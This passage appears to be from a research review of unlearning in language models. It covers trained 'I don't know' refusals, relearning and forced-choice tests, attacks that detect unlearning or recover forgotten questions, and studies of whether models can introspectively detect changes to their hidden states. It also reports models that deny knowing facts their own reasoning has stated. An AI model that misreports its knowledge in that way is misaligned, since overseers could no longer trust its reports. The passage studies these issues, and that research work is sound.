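- When the model has to choose an option, the forgotten answer is neither consistently its first choice nor consistently its last, since either pattern would give the answer away.
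- The model declines questions about the forget set but not about the retain set.
- It performs about as well as before on everything else.

FASD's *knowledge channel* applies NPO's loss separately to each token that carries the answer and sums the results. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", the loss applies only to the tokens of the name.

The *behavior channel* trains the model to refuse. The model writes eight replies to each forget-set question. A frozen copy of the original model is prompted to act as if it has no information about the person. The model being trained learns to match this copy's next-token probabilities at every position in those replies.

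The frozen copy still knows the answer, however. If a reply has already reached "Jasper", the copy will tend to continue with "Norwood" and so teach the name again. FASD prevents this by masking. It sets the probability of each blocked token to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\tilde p(v) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v\notin B]}{\sum_{u\notin B}p(u)}$$

Here $p$ is the copy's prediction and $B$ is the set of blocked tokens. The first token of the name is always in $B$, and a later token is added only when the reply already contains the part of the name before it.

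A third objective covers the retain set, where the frozen copy's prompt includes the right answer.

Chen and colleagues used MLLMU-Bench, a set of invented people with photographs and biographies. They taught the profiles to three models and then unlearned 5% of the people. The test split asks about the same forgotten people, with reworded questions and altered images. Multiple-choice accuracy was:

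| Model | Forget split, before | Forget split, after | Test split, before | Test split, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 49.17% | 1.67% | 49.17% | 7.50% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.67% | 5.00% | 60.83% | 40.00% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.67% | 19.17% | 41.67% | 35.83% |

### Why the scores fall below chance

A model that guessed among the four options would get about 30 of the 120 questions right. The smaller Qwen model got two right. Such a low score could come from over-suppression or from refusals to choose.

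Refusals explain most of the 8-billion-parameter model's shortfall. It replied "I don't know" to 70% of the questions, and the scoring counted each refusal as wrong. It got six of the other 36 questions right, compared with about nine expected from guessing.

When Chen and colleagues required the model to name an option, it got 19 right, or 15.83%. Random guessing would produce a score that low only about 1% of the time. But when they asked each question with the options in four different orders, accuracy averaged 27.71%, so the model's preference for certain positions probably caused the low score. That average was 56.04% before unlearning, so FASD eliminated about nine-tenths of the model's advantage over guessing. The model also ranked the right answer last about a quarter of the time, as expected by chance, so at least on these questions, picking the option it ranked last would not reveal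 the right answer.

Chen and colleagues report these controls only for the larger Qwen model. The smaller model would score 1.67% if it refused about 93% of the questions and guessed on the rest, but over-suppression could also have contributed to that score.

The published figures also make it possible to match refusals to forced choices question by question, which was missing from the evidence on "I don't know" training. For comparison, Chen and colleagues made the original model refuse in two ways that leave its weights unchanged:

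| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Questions refused | Share of refused questions it got right when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Original, instructed to say "I don't know" | 100% | 43% |
| Original, steered towards refusal | 92.5% | 45% |
| FASD | 70% | 17% |

The first two versions often refused to answer questions even when they could pick out the correct answer. With FASD, the model refused questions on which it did no better than guessing, as expected if its refusals reflect ignorance.

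However, instructing the original model to refuse lowered its forced-choice accuracy from 64.17% to 43.33%, although its knowledge was intact. A strong tendency to refuse can therefore lower a score that is meant to measure knowledge despite refusals. This may have happened with FASD too. Forced-choice accuracy was still 58.33% without the behavior channel, so the knowledge channel did little by itself. Accuracy was 50.00% without the knowledge channel and fell to 15.83% only when both channels were used.

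Chen and colleagues also tried irrelevant prefixes, rewording, jailbreaks and prompts that began the answer for the model. None of these attacks recovered the facts, but they all changed only the prompt.

### Forgotten people in altered pictures

The 8-billion-parameter model's score of 40% on the test split is harder to explain as honest ignorance. The test split changes both the wording and the image. Accuracy was 3.89% when only the wording changed, so the altered images probably caused most of the difference. The model got 48 of 120 questions right, well above the 30 expected from guessing, and any refusals would have lowered the score. Some of the excess might come from clues in a photograph that a model never taught the facts could also use, but without such a model for comparison, residual knowledge is the more natural explanation.

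The problem is wider on open questions. On the forget split, the three models' answers shared almost no words with the reference answers (ROUGE-L scores between 0 and 0.080), as expected from refusals. On the test split, the scores were 0.348, 0.329 and 0.203, close to the 0.319, 0.354 and 0.227 measured before unlearning. Consistent refusals would have brought these scores near zero, so the models must have kept answering many questions about people they had supposedly forgotten. Word overlap can't show whether those answers were right or made up, but either way, the learned "I don't know" seems to depend partly on the particular photograph, when it should depend on the person.

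### The same refusal before and after relearning

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues ran the kind of relearning test that ReVa and FASD lack. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to reply "No idea" to 100 questions about five lesser-known historical topics, including the Cod Wars, fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

They compared two losses with the same target reply. One is the ordinary loss, $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the next token of "No idea". Their own method, JensUn, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

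$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Let $q$ be the probability the model gives to the target refusal token. The gradient with respect to the model's raw token scores provably has size $2(1-q)$ for the ordinary loss and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ for JensUn. At $q = 0.01$ these are about 1.98 and 0.05. The ordinary loss therefore changes the model most at the start of training, when it is least likely to refuse, and this does lasting damage to its other answers. JensUn makes smaller changes at the start and can train for longer.

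Singh and colleagues counted a fact as remembered if the model gave it in response to any of several rewordings, with or without other questions and answers placed in front. By this strict test, the original model remembered 76% of the facts. After 400 steps of unlearning, they retrained each model on either unrelated facts or the retain set:

| Loss | After unlearning | After retraining on unrelated facts | After retraining on the retain set |
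|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Both models were trained to give the same reply and almost never gave the forgotten answers, but one still held at least half of the facts. The length of training also mattered. After only 200 steps of JensUn, retraining on the retain set brought back 23% of the facts.

In a harder test, researchers retrained the JensUn model on the forgotten answers for two topics and asked it about the other three. After 1,000 steps, it answered 9 of 60 questions correctly. This is fairly good evidence that the facts were removed, but the model might still have held some of them and answered "No idea" because the retraining hadn't removed that habit. A forced-choice test after retraining would help rule this out.

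Where a refusal begins in a reply may also matter. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that placing the refusal straight after the question taught a model to suppress answers superficially, and that more facts came back after relearning. A model can learn to always refuse immediately by changing only how its replies begin. The paper reports that training worked better when the model sometimes began an answer before refusing.

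### Refusals that spread to neighboring questions

A model also misreports its knowledge if it says "No idea" about something it still knows. Singh and colleagues checked for this with 400 retain-set questions on subjects close to the forgotten ones, each asked in ten wordings. Of the 4,000 replies, 4.2% were either refusals (3.4%) or broken repetitions of refusal words (0.8%). This combined rate ranged from 0.5% for questions about space missions to 9.0% for those related to the Cod Wars. About 12% of the questions got such a reply in at least one wording.

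These figures probably understate the spread, because the questions come from the retain set, on which the model was trained to answer as before. The original model may also have refused occasionally, which would have the opposite effect. On 100 questions left out of training, which are a fairer test, accuracy fell from 60.1% to 56.0%, but this drop includes wrong answers as well as refusals.

Other experiments suggest that refusals easily spread to material the model should still handle unless training prevents it. FASD refused 1.16% of retained questions, but without its retain-set objective it refused all of them. *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* (2026) found that a refusal component trained on forgotten concepts also reacted to retained images that partly resembled them. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), pushing Zephyr's forget-set hidden states towards a refusal direction made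 it refuse 37.5% of harmless instructions, compared with 9.6% for a random direction. ReVa uses a similar push on the same model. Its general knowledge did not decline, which suggests that it avoided most of this effect, although its instruction-following score fell from 99% to 94.6%.

### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer, so a forgotten fact can appear there even if the answer is a refusal. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, added written reasoning to TOFU's questions about invented authors and taught the result to a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters. They then compared three kinds of "I don't know" training:

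- Direct training replaces both the reasoning and the answer with a short statement of ignorance.
- Answer-only training keeps the original reasoning as context and replaces just the answer.
- Reasoned training replaces the reasoning with a passage that considers the question, grows uncertain and ends without an answer.

They scored forgetting separately for the answers and the reasoning, from 0 for none to 1 for complete:

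| Training | Answers, 2 authors | Reasoning, 2 authors | Answers, 20 authors | Reasoning, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Answer-only | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Reasoned | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

Answer-only training teaches the model to say "I don't know" immediately after reasoning that has found the answer. For example, a model might work out that a book by the invented author Xin Lee Williams won the Northern Star Award and then deny knowing which award it won. This contradiction is visible in the model's own text without a probe, but anyone who sees only the answers about two authors will miss it, and answer-only training will look best to them.

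Reasoned training has the best average for two authors once general usefulness is included, but the model's reasoning imitates training passages written by GPT-4o, which was instructed to make them "look as if a language model is genuinely trying to reason". One passage, for example, includes the question of who Williams is. The unlearned model learns to imitate such passages whether or not it still holds the fact, so its hesitation is no better evidence that the fact is gone than a bare "I don't know".

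The scores also lack a proper baseline for a model that doesn't know the facts. Before the model had learned anything about the authors, its answers already contained about 40% of the reference wording, so a model that was never taught the facts would not score 1 either.

The refusals also depended on how much the model reasoned. When Yoon and colleagues made the model skip its reasoning or limit it to one short phrase, forgotten answers often reappeared. They report that direct training seemed to achieve complete forgetting by the fourth pass through the data when the model reasoned normally, but that the answers still overlapped heavily with the forgotten ones when it did not. The claim of complete forgetting is hard to reconcile with direct training's score of 0.34 for answers after the same number of passes. Still, most of the methods they tested showed the same gap between normal and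 restricted reasoning, which suggests that the models had learned to refuse at the end of a familiar kind of reasoning but could still produce the fact more directly.

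## Signs of unlearning that an outside observer can detect

Even when training hides an answer completely, it may leave signs that someone has altered the model. Suppose a model has unlearned Marta Zelinek's birthplace. An outsider who studies it might draw any of these conclusions:

- Someone altered the model.
- The alteration removed Marta's birthplace in particular.
- Marta was born in Brno.

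These conclusions need different evidence, and published results on detecting unlearning mostly support weaker versions of the first two.

### Telling an unlearned model from its original

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to judge whether an answer came from a model before or after unlearning. (They are not the group that developed FASD.) A web summary of the paper, Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, describes the experiments. The researchers took four chat models with 7 to 34 billion parameters and had them unlearn WMDP's material with RMU or NPO. They then built each classifier as follows:

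1. They put the same questions to the original and unlearned versions of a model. Half the questions came from WMDP and half from MMLU, the general exam.
2. They turned each answer into a list of numbers, using either the text alone or the model's activations just before it computed its token scores.
3. They trained a small two-layer network to label each answer "original" or "unlearned", and tested it on new questions.

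For Zephyr-7B after NPO, a classifier using the text alone was 99% to 100% accurate on every kind of question, compared with 50% for guessing. Papernotes attributes this to general damage. Gu and colleagues' NPO version of the same model could hardly answer general-knowledge questions, which an observer could notice without a classifier.

RMU is harder to detect from text. The table includes a third kind of question, ordinary chat requests from a collection called UltraChat, which the classifiers never saw in training:

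| Model after RMU | Classifier trained on | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | WMDP and MMLU | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | WMDP only | 95.5% | 51.8% | 55.2% |
| Yi, 34 billion parameters | WMDP and MMLU | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% |

The second row shows that the signs that identify an RMU model on forget-set questions are of little use on other questions, where a classifier has to learn a separate, fainter pattern. The UltraChat column is probably the best guide to how well the classifier would do on a kind of question it wasn't trained on.

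Chen and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, a page that collects the paper's results, lists text-based detection accuracies of 53.7% for Zephyr-7B and 76.9% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, slightly less than for the smaller Llama. The four models also come from different families, so they differ in more than size.

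Detecting RMU from activations instead of text was generally more than 90% accurate on unrelated questions, but an observer needs access to the model's internals to read activations.

These figures are for single answers, but an observer can ask more than one question. At 79% accuracy per answer, a majority vote over 15 answers would be right about 99% of the time if the errors were independent. The errors may be correlated, since a classifier could consistently misclassify one model's style.

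A bigger obstacle is that the classifier is trained on labeled answers from both the original and unlearned versions of a model, and an outsider who had both could compare them directly. More realistically, the outsider would train the classifier on other models. According to Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on Llama-3.1-8B (test)*, a classifier that used Llama's activations was 99.6% accurate with the best choice of training model and 75.0% to 82.5% accurate with three others.

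### Where the trace lies

To locate the trace, Chen and colleagues collected activations for questions unrelated to the forget set and looked for the direction along which they varied most. If each row of $\tilde H$ is one answer's activation minus the average, a singular value decomposition gives

$$\tilde H = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad p_i = \tilde h_i \cdot v_1$$

where $v_1$ is the first column of $V$ and $p_i$ is answer $i$'s position along that direction. After NPO, these positions shifted clearly at the model's final layer. After RMU, they did not shift there, but they did at earlier layers, in the parts of the network that RMU had modified. In Yi-34B these were layers 13 to 15.

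The two losses may explain this. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* explains that RMU's loss penalizes any movement of hidden states on retained text. NPO's loss does not constrain them. Even with retain-set training added, a model can keep predicting the right words while its hidden states drift.

RMU's penalty keeps the drift on ordinary text small but not zero, and later layers seem to spread the remaining drift over many directions. Chen and colleagues did separate Zephyr's final-layer activations with UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional data as a map. However, they used a version that receives the labels, which can itself push the two groups apart on the map. The classifiers' accuracy on new questions is better evidence that the trace is real.

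### Whether ordinary fine-tuning leaves the same trace

The classifiers' training data covered only original and unlearned models. Other kinds of fine-tuning also leave traces, and the classifiers were not trained to distinguish these from the traces of unlearning.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as teaching them false facts about baking cakes. None involved unlearning. The researchers ran unrelated web text through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in hidden states over the first few words. When they added this difference to the model's hidden states as it answered everyday requests, the model produced text resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these results identified specific details of the training over 30 times better than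 agents that could only chat with the models. *Diff Mining* likewise found that differences in token scores on unrelated text reveal what a model was fine-tuned on.

Narrow training of any kind can be expected to leave a trace that shows up on unrelated questions, and most unlearning is narrow training. In the 2025 experiments, mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. A broad retain set may similarly reduce the trace left by unlearning.

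A fair test would fine-tune the original model on harmless material for equally long, with the same retain set, and check whether a classifier can distinguish the result from an unlearned model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a similar control to look for secret triggers. It fine-tunes a benign model to match the suspect one, then searches for prompts on which their activations still differ. Until someone runs such a test for unlearning, the results for RMU and NPO are evidence that a model differs from its original, but not yet that it has undergone unlearning.

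Detecting that a model has been unlearned does not show that the unlearning failed. A model that was never taught the removed material would also differ from the original, and a classifier trained on the two could probably learn to tell them apart. The strict definition requires an unlearned model to resemble the never-taught one, and Chen and colleagues did not compare those two.

### Identifying which question a model unlearned

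In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) go a step beyond Chen and colleagues by assuming that unlearning took place and asking which question it targeted. *FUMA*, a draft of the same work by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, gives the details.

They made each copy of Llama-2-7B unlearn a single question and its answer, drawn from TOFU or RWKU. The observer then gets the unlearned model and five questions, exactly one of which it has unlearned. The main results cover 101 models:

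| Signal | Correct, questions from any topic | Correct, questions from one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 reads the model's answers | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Loss on the question | 19.8% | 14.8% |
| Size of the gradient | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| Gradient ratio | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The gradient measures how strongly the loss on a question responds to small changes in the weights. Mou and colleagues suggest that unlearning raises the loss sharply around one question but not around neighboring ones, so the gradient for that question is large even if its loss isn't unusually high.

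The ratio works so well because of how they trained the models. They left the original weights frozen and put all the changes into an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The score for question $q$ is

$$s(q) = \frac{\text{average gradient size in the adapter}}{\text{average gradient size in the other weights}}$$

The ratio still identified the right question for 98% of the models when there were 1,000 candidates instead of five. A version that first narrowed down the topic, without a preset list of candidates, identified the right question among 2,878 about famous people for 90% of 30 models.

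An observer can calculate this ratio only with access to the weights, and only if the developer hasn't merged the adapter into the model before release. The gradient in the other weights alone identified the right question 32.7% of the time. Mou and colleagues argue that the method should extend to full fine-tuning because the adapter's size made no difference, but an observer can still see a larger adapter separately from the other weights. They list full fine-tuning as future work.

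The published abstract mentions four unlearning methods, but all the attack results in the draft are for gradient difference, which the researchers chose after comparing the four. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence about NPO, RMU or "I don't know" training.

The test also cannot show that anyone altered a model, because it always returns one of the candidate questions, even for an untouched model with an unrelated adapter. A useful control would be to train an adapter to give a new answer to one question and check whether the ratio singles out that question too.

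Unlearning can target a question without removing the fact that answers it. Mou and colleagues report one model's answers about where the invented author Evelyn Desmet was born. After 600 passes, the length of training used for the main results, the model still correctly answered Brussels. By 700, it answered Montreal. Another model still named the right genre for an author after 900 passes. The gradient ratio can therefore point to a fact that the model will still state when asked.

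### Refusals that give away their subject

Whether an observer can tell from text alone what a model has unlearned seems to depend on the unlearning method. GPT-4 may have scored near chance because gradient difference had left Mou and colleagues' models giving plausible answers. A model that refuses a few questions and answers everything else can be easy to spot.

In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) tried to recover forgotten questions from the text that unlearned models produce. They tested three models on three datasets, including TOFU, and used NPO, LUNAR and DPO, a form of preference training that here favors refusals over the old answers. Seeing only the models' text, and knowing only questions from the retain set, they identified the forgotten subject in every run and reconstructed between 86% and 95% of the forgotten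 questions, depending on the dataset. Between 58% and 68% of the questions they reconstructed were in the forget set. Many of the rest were probably neighboring questions that the models had also begun to refuse.

On one dataset, Au and colleagues recovered 96% of the forgotten questions from NPO models, even though the models' answers shared no words with the forgotten ones. Revealing which question was forgotten can itself do harm. If a medical assistant refuses to discuss one patient's psychiatric care but answers freely about other patients, the refusal suggests that the patient received such care.

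An observer could recover 78% of questions on average from LUNAR models, compared with 97% from DPO models and 94% from NPO models. The hardest case was a LUNAR version of Gemma that refused questions about the forgotten subject in much the same way as questions about unknown subjects, a rare instance where resembling real ignorance also protects privacy.

This protection is incomplete. Au and colleagues assume that the forgotten subject also appears in the retain set. If a model knew the birthplaces of 200 novelists but had never learned that of another novelist, Marta, its "I don't know" would also stand out. An isolated refusal is good evidence that the model won't state the kind of fact about one person that it states about similar people, but it doesn't show whether the fact was suppressed, removed or never learned.

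### Recovering the fact itself

None of these experiments recovers an answer. Chen and colleagues' classifiers only label replies as coming from the original or the unlearned model, Mou and colleagues start from a list of questions, and Au and colleagues reconstruct only questions.

Some studies recover removed text, usually by comparing a model before and after unlearning. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) found that unlearning can let an observer reconstruct the removed texts. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that comparing the two models identifies removed data better than using the original model alone. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* found that even when a model is retrained from scratch without the data, an observer with the token scores of both the original and retrained models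 can extract some of that data.

In that last case, a model retrained without Marta's birthplace can't contain it, so the answer must come from the old model, and comparing the two only shows where to look. Such a leak is a serious privacy problem for anyone who has released both versions, but it isn't evidence that the new model retains the knowledge. An observer who has only the unlearned model is most likely to find the answer through over-suppression, if training has made "Brno" suspiciously improbable.

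### Information that the model may not be able to use

The activations of a model unlearned with RMU or NPO contain information that distinguishes it from the original model, and its text sometimes does too. This does not establish that the model itself could detect the alteration.

The classifiers were trained on thousands of labeled answers from both the original and the unlearned model, but an unlearned model has no copy of the original to compare itself with. Without one, it can't detect a shift along $v_1$, which is measured relative to the original's activations. The gradient ratio is even less accessible to it, because a model doesn't compute gradients when it answers a question.

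A model could learn to respond to such a trace, as it can learn to respond to an unfamiliar name. But a classifier's success does not show that any later layer uses the trace. Similarly, Rupa and Andy's probe found a signal for memorized text that the model hardly needed in order to recite it. Testing whether models can report that someone changed what they know requires asking them and controlling for what they could guess from the conversation.

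## Whether a model can tell that its own knowledge was altered

An unlearned model might find out in three ways that someone altered its knowledge. A person could tell it, or it could read about the change in a document. It could infer the change from a conspicuous gap in its knowledge or from odd answers it has given. Or it could produce an *introspective report*, a statement about its own internal state that depends on that state and not only on the text it has read.

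No published experiment appears to have asked unlearned models whether someone had removed knowledge from them. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from experiments in which researchers disturbed a model's hidden states while it ran, edited its written reasoning, or taught it something new and asked what had changed.

One prompt in *Latent Introspection* (2026) comes close to asking whether a model can tell that its knowledge was altered. It says that a researcher has fine-tuned the model's weights to make some concept more prominent, and asks whether the model detects this. But the study temporarily changed the model's hidden states instead of fine-tuning it, and labels this prompt "Incorrect Target".

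### Being told and working it out

A developer can write in a model's instructions that the model has unlearned Marta Zelinek's birthplace, and the model can repeat this when a user asks. The statement may be true, but the model would give the same answer if the developer had never carried out the unlearning.

Training text can have a similar effect. Several unlearning papers on the web concern Harry Potter. A model trained on them might guess that developers removed its knowledge of those books, whether or not they did. Training can also teach a model to give a false history. For example, TOFU's "I don't know" training teaches a model to say that the material was never in its training data.

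A model might infer from its own output that its knowledge was altered. For example, it might notice that it can list a novelist's books and knows where 200 other novelists were born, but can't say where this one was born. It might also notice that its last three answers were gibberish. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a model sees unusual replies earlier in a conversation and concludes that someone has jailbroken it. Lindsey does not count this as introspection, because the model has only read its own output. Au and colleagues, as outside observers, used the same kind of evidence to work out what models had forgotten.

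Models are not very good at noticing when someone has altered their text. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four large reasoning models on science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They altered half of the models' written reasoning, warned the models that it might have been altered, and asked whether it had. Accuracy was usually only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. Even when they deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on two of the three question sets were not significantly better than chance. In early tests without the warning, the models did no better than chance.

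In a further test, the researchers told the models that one step had been changed and asked which one. On general-knowledge questions, the models identified an inserted, irrelevant step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. They identified where a step had been deleted only a few percent of the time. A deleted step is the closer parallel to a removed fact, although some steps may be so redundant that deleting them leaves no noticeable gap.

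The models were also about as good at detecting changes to other models' reasoning as changes to their own, so they were probably just spotting flaws in a text. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) proposes a different test, in which researchers corrupt the model's answer and check whether the model reacts without being asked. This avoids a problem with direct questions, which is that some models tend to say yes whenever they are asked if they have detected something.

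### Why an introspective report of removal is difficult

Without a copy of its earlier version, a model can't check what information was removed. Unless the removal left some trace, the model can't distinguish a removed fact from one it never learned.

This follows from the strict definition of unlearning. Suppose researchers ask unlearned and never-taught models, in the same words, whether someone removed Marta's birthplace from them. Let $\tau$ be the total variation distance between the two distributions of models, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. Then

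$$\big|P(\text{yes} \mid \text{unlearned}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{never-taught})\big| \le \tau$$

If $\tau$ is 0.05 and never-taught models wrongly answer yes 10% of the time, unlearned models can answer yes at most 15% of the time. After exact unlearning, $\tau$ is zero and the two rates are equal. So if a model could reliably report a removal by introspection, its unlearning would fall short of the strict standard.

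In practice, unlearning leaves traces in a model, and outside classifiers can detect some of them. To find out whether the model could use them too, researchers would have to test whether its reports about its own knowledge depend on them.

### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, developed a method for testing whether a model's reports depend on its hidden states. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate and would change if the state it describes changed. The state must also affect the report internally, not through text the model has already written. The model must represent the fact about its state before stating it, though the experiments offer only indirect evidence that this last condition is met.

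The main experiment, called concept injection, works like this:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word such as "dust" and record its hidden state just before it replies. Subtract the average hidden state for other words. The result is a vector that represents the concept.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
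3. Add the vector to the hidden states at one layer while the model reads the question and writes its reply.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

A trial succeeds only if the model gives a coherent reply, says it detects a thought before mentioning the concept, and names the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the vector was added at the most effective strength, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials with no injection, the production models Lindsey tested gave essentially no false alarms.

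Lindsey also injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes more often, so the injection had not simply biased it toward yes.

Other results suggest that the ability is narrow. Lindsey also asked the model if it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. Injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. An unlearned model would usually be in this position, since nobody would have told it what to look for. Opus 4.1 also found vectors in random directions harder to detect than concepts, noticing them on 9 of 100 trials and only when they were much larger.

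### Noticing that something is wrong but not what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two very large open models, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in 53.9% of its usable replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither model reported one in the trials without injection (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of replies, and Llama in at most 12.9%.

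The models' wrong guesses were mostly unrelated to the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", and the rest tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often, at least for injections in later layers. They conclude that the models detect an anomaly without having access to its content, and that a model usually names the right concept only because the injection keeps pushing it to talk about that concept.

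The sense of an anomaly was itself unreliable. At some layers, Qwen said yes as often when asked whether a researcher had injected a thought into another model as when asked about its own thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where this did not happen. Even at those layers, in one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so some of the detection was real, but a yes is weak evidence of detection without control questions like these.

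In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel question what the models detect. In Lindsey's experiment, every injection also put the model in an unusual state, so its answers can't show which of the two it was responding to. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often classified these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate option, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

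Singh and colleagues conclude that the results fit a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They don't claim that the models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach models to make the distinction. They also require more for introspection than dependence on an internal state. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state grew too large would detect many injections, but they wouldn't say it monitors itself. By the looser definition used here, its output would still be an introspective report.

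Under either definition, if a model reported that something felt wrong when a user mentioned Marta, the cause could be a removed fact, an unfamiliar name or a strangely worded question. A model might also detect a disturbance but name the wrong missing fact, much as Qwen answered "apple".

Singh and colleagues also reexamined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words predicted the labels as well as the models did. A test of unlearned models would need a similar control, since a model could guess from the question alone that developers are more likely to remove hazardous biology than cake recipes.

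### Models that could not report a change

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and found no ability to report alterations to their own computation. Ferrara changed the hidden states at one layer while a model worked on an ordinary test question, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. In matched trials, Ferrara asked the same thing but altered nothing.

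Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the answers separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A statistical test indicated that any advantage over guessing was below 0.15 percentage points.

Yet linear probes on the hidden states detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. Probes on later layers made no errors on the 48 test examples. Ferrara also fine-tuned Qwen on 800 examples to report such alterations. The fine-tuned model correctly classified all 100 altered trials, which used random directions absent from its training, and all 100 unaltered trials.

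The result is very precise for the Qwen and Mistral models but much less precise for the other six. All 11,216 pairs come from those two models, which are also the only ones Ferrara probed. The comparison of all eight models uses 508 pairs. The smallest model hardly ever gave an answer that Ferrara could score, and a reasoning model lost two-thirds of its altered trials because its reasoning ran past the length limit.

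A model's denial that anything changed is weak evidence that nothing inside it registered the change. Qwen almost always said that nothing had changed, so its answers could not separate trials with an alteration from trials without one. But its stated confidence was lower after an alteration, and this separated the trials with an AUROC of 0.647. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern inside their models. On trials where a model denied detecting anything, its middle layers often favored "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection, but later layers suppressed this.

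### Why other experiments found the opposite

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, got much better results from eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They disturbed the hidden states for one sentence in two ways that carry no meaning. Gaussian noise adds random numbers. Dropout sets each entry of a vector to zero with probability $p$ and rescales the others:

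$$x_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ x_i/(1-p) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the models saw two sentences, all of them could tell which one the researchers had disturbed. Every model was right around 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%.

The researchers then showed the models a single sentence and asked if anyone had disturbed it. Without a disturbance, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths, most models said yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for noise. The same disturbances did not make the models say yes to questions such as whether an English sentence was in French. The models could still answer simple questions about the sentences at the strengths used.

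Several differences could explain why Ferrara found nothing. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed a whole sentence at every layer, while Ferrara altered one layer. Fornasiere's group also read only the model's most probable next token, whereas Ferrara's models had to write a structured report. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B, which was one of the three weaker models at judging single sentences.

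A model can also detect a disturbance without reporting it. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 located disturbed sentences accurately, but it rarely answered yes when shown a single sentence and asked whether it was disturbed. Fornasiere and colleagues compared versions from different stages of its training and found that preference training had made it more likely to respond no to any question without a clear answer.

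Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, show that a model's ability to detect a disturbance depends heavily on where it is added. In a related 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, they added a vector four times as long as a typical hidden state to one of nine sentences. They then asked the model which sentence had been altered, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

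| Stage of training | Injection at layer | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
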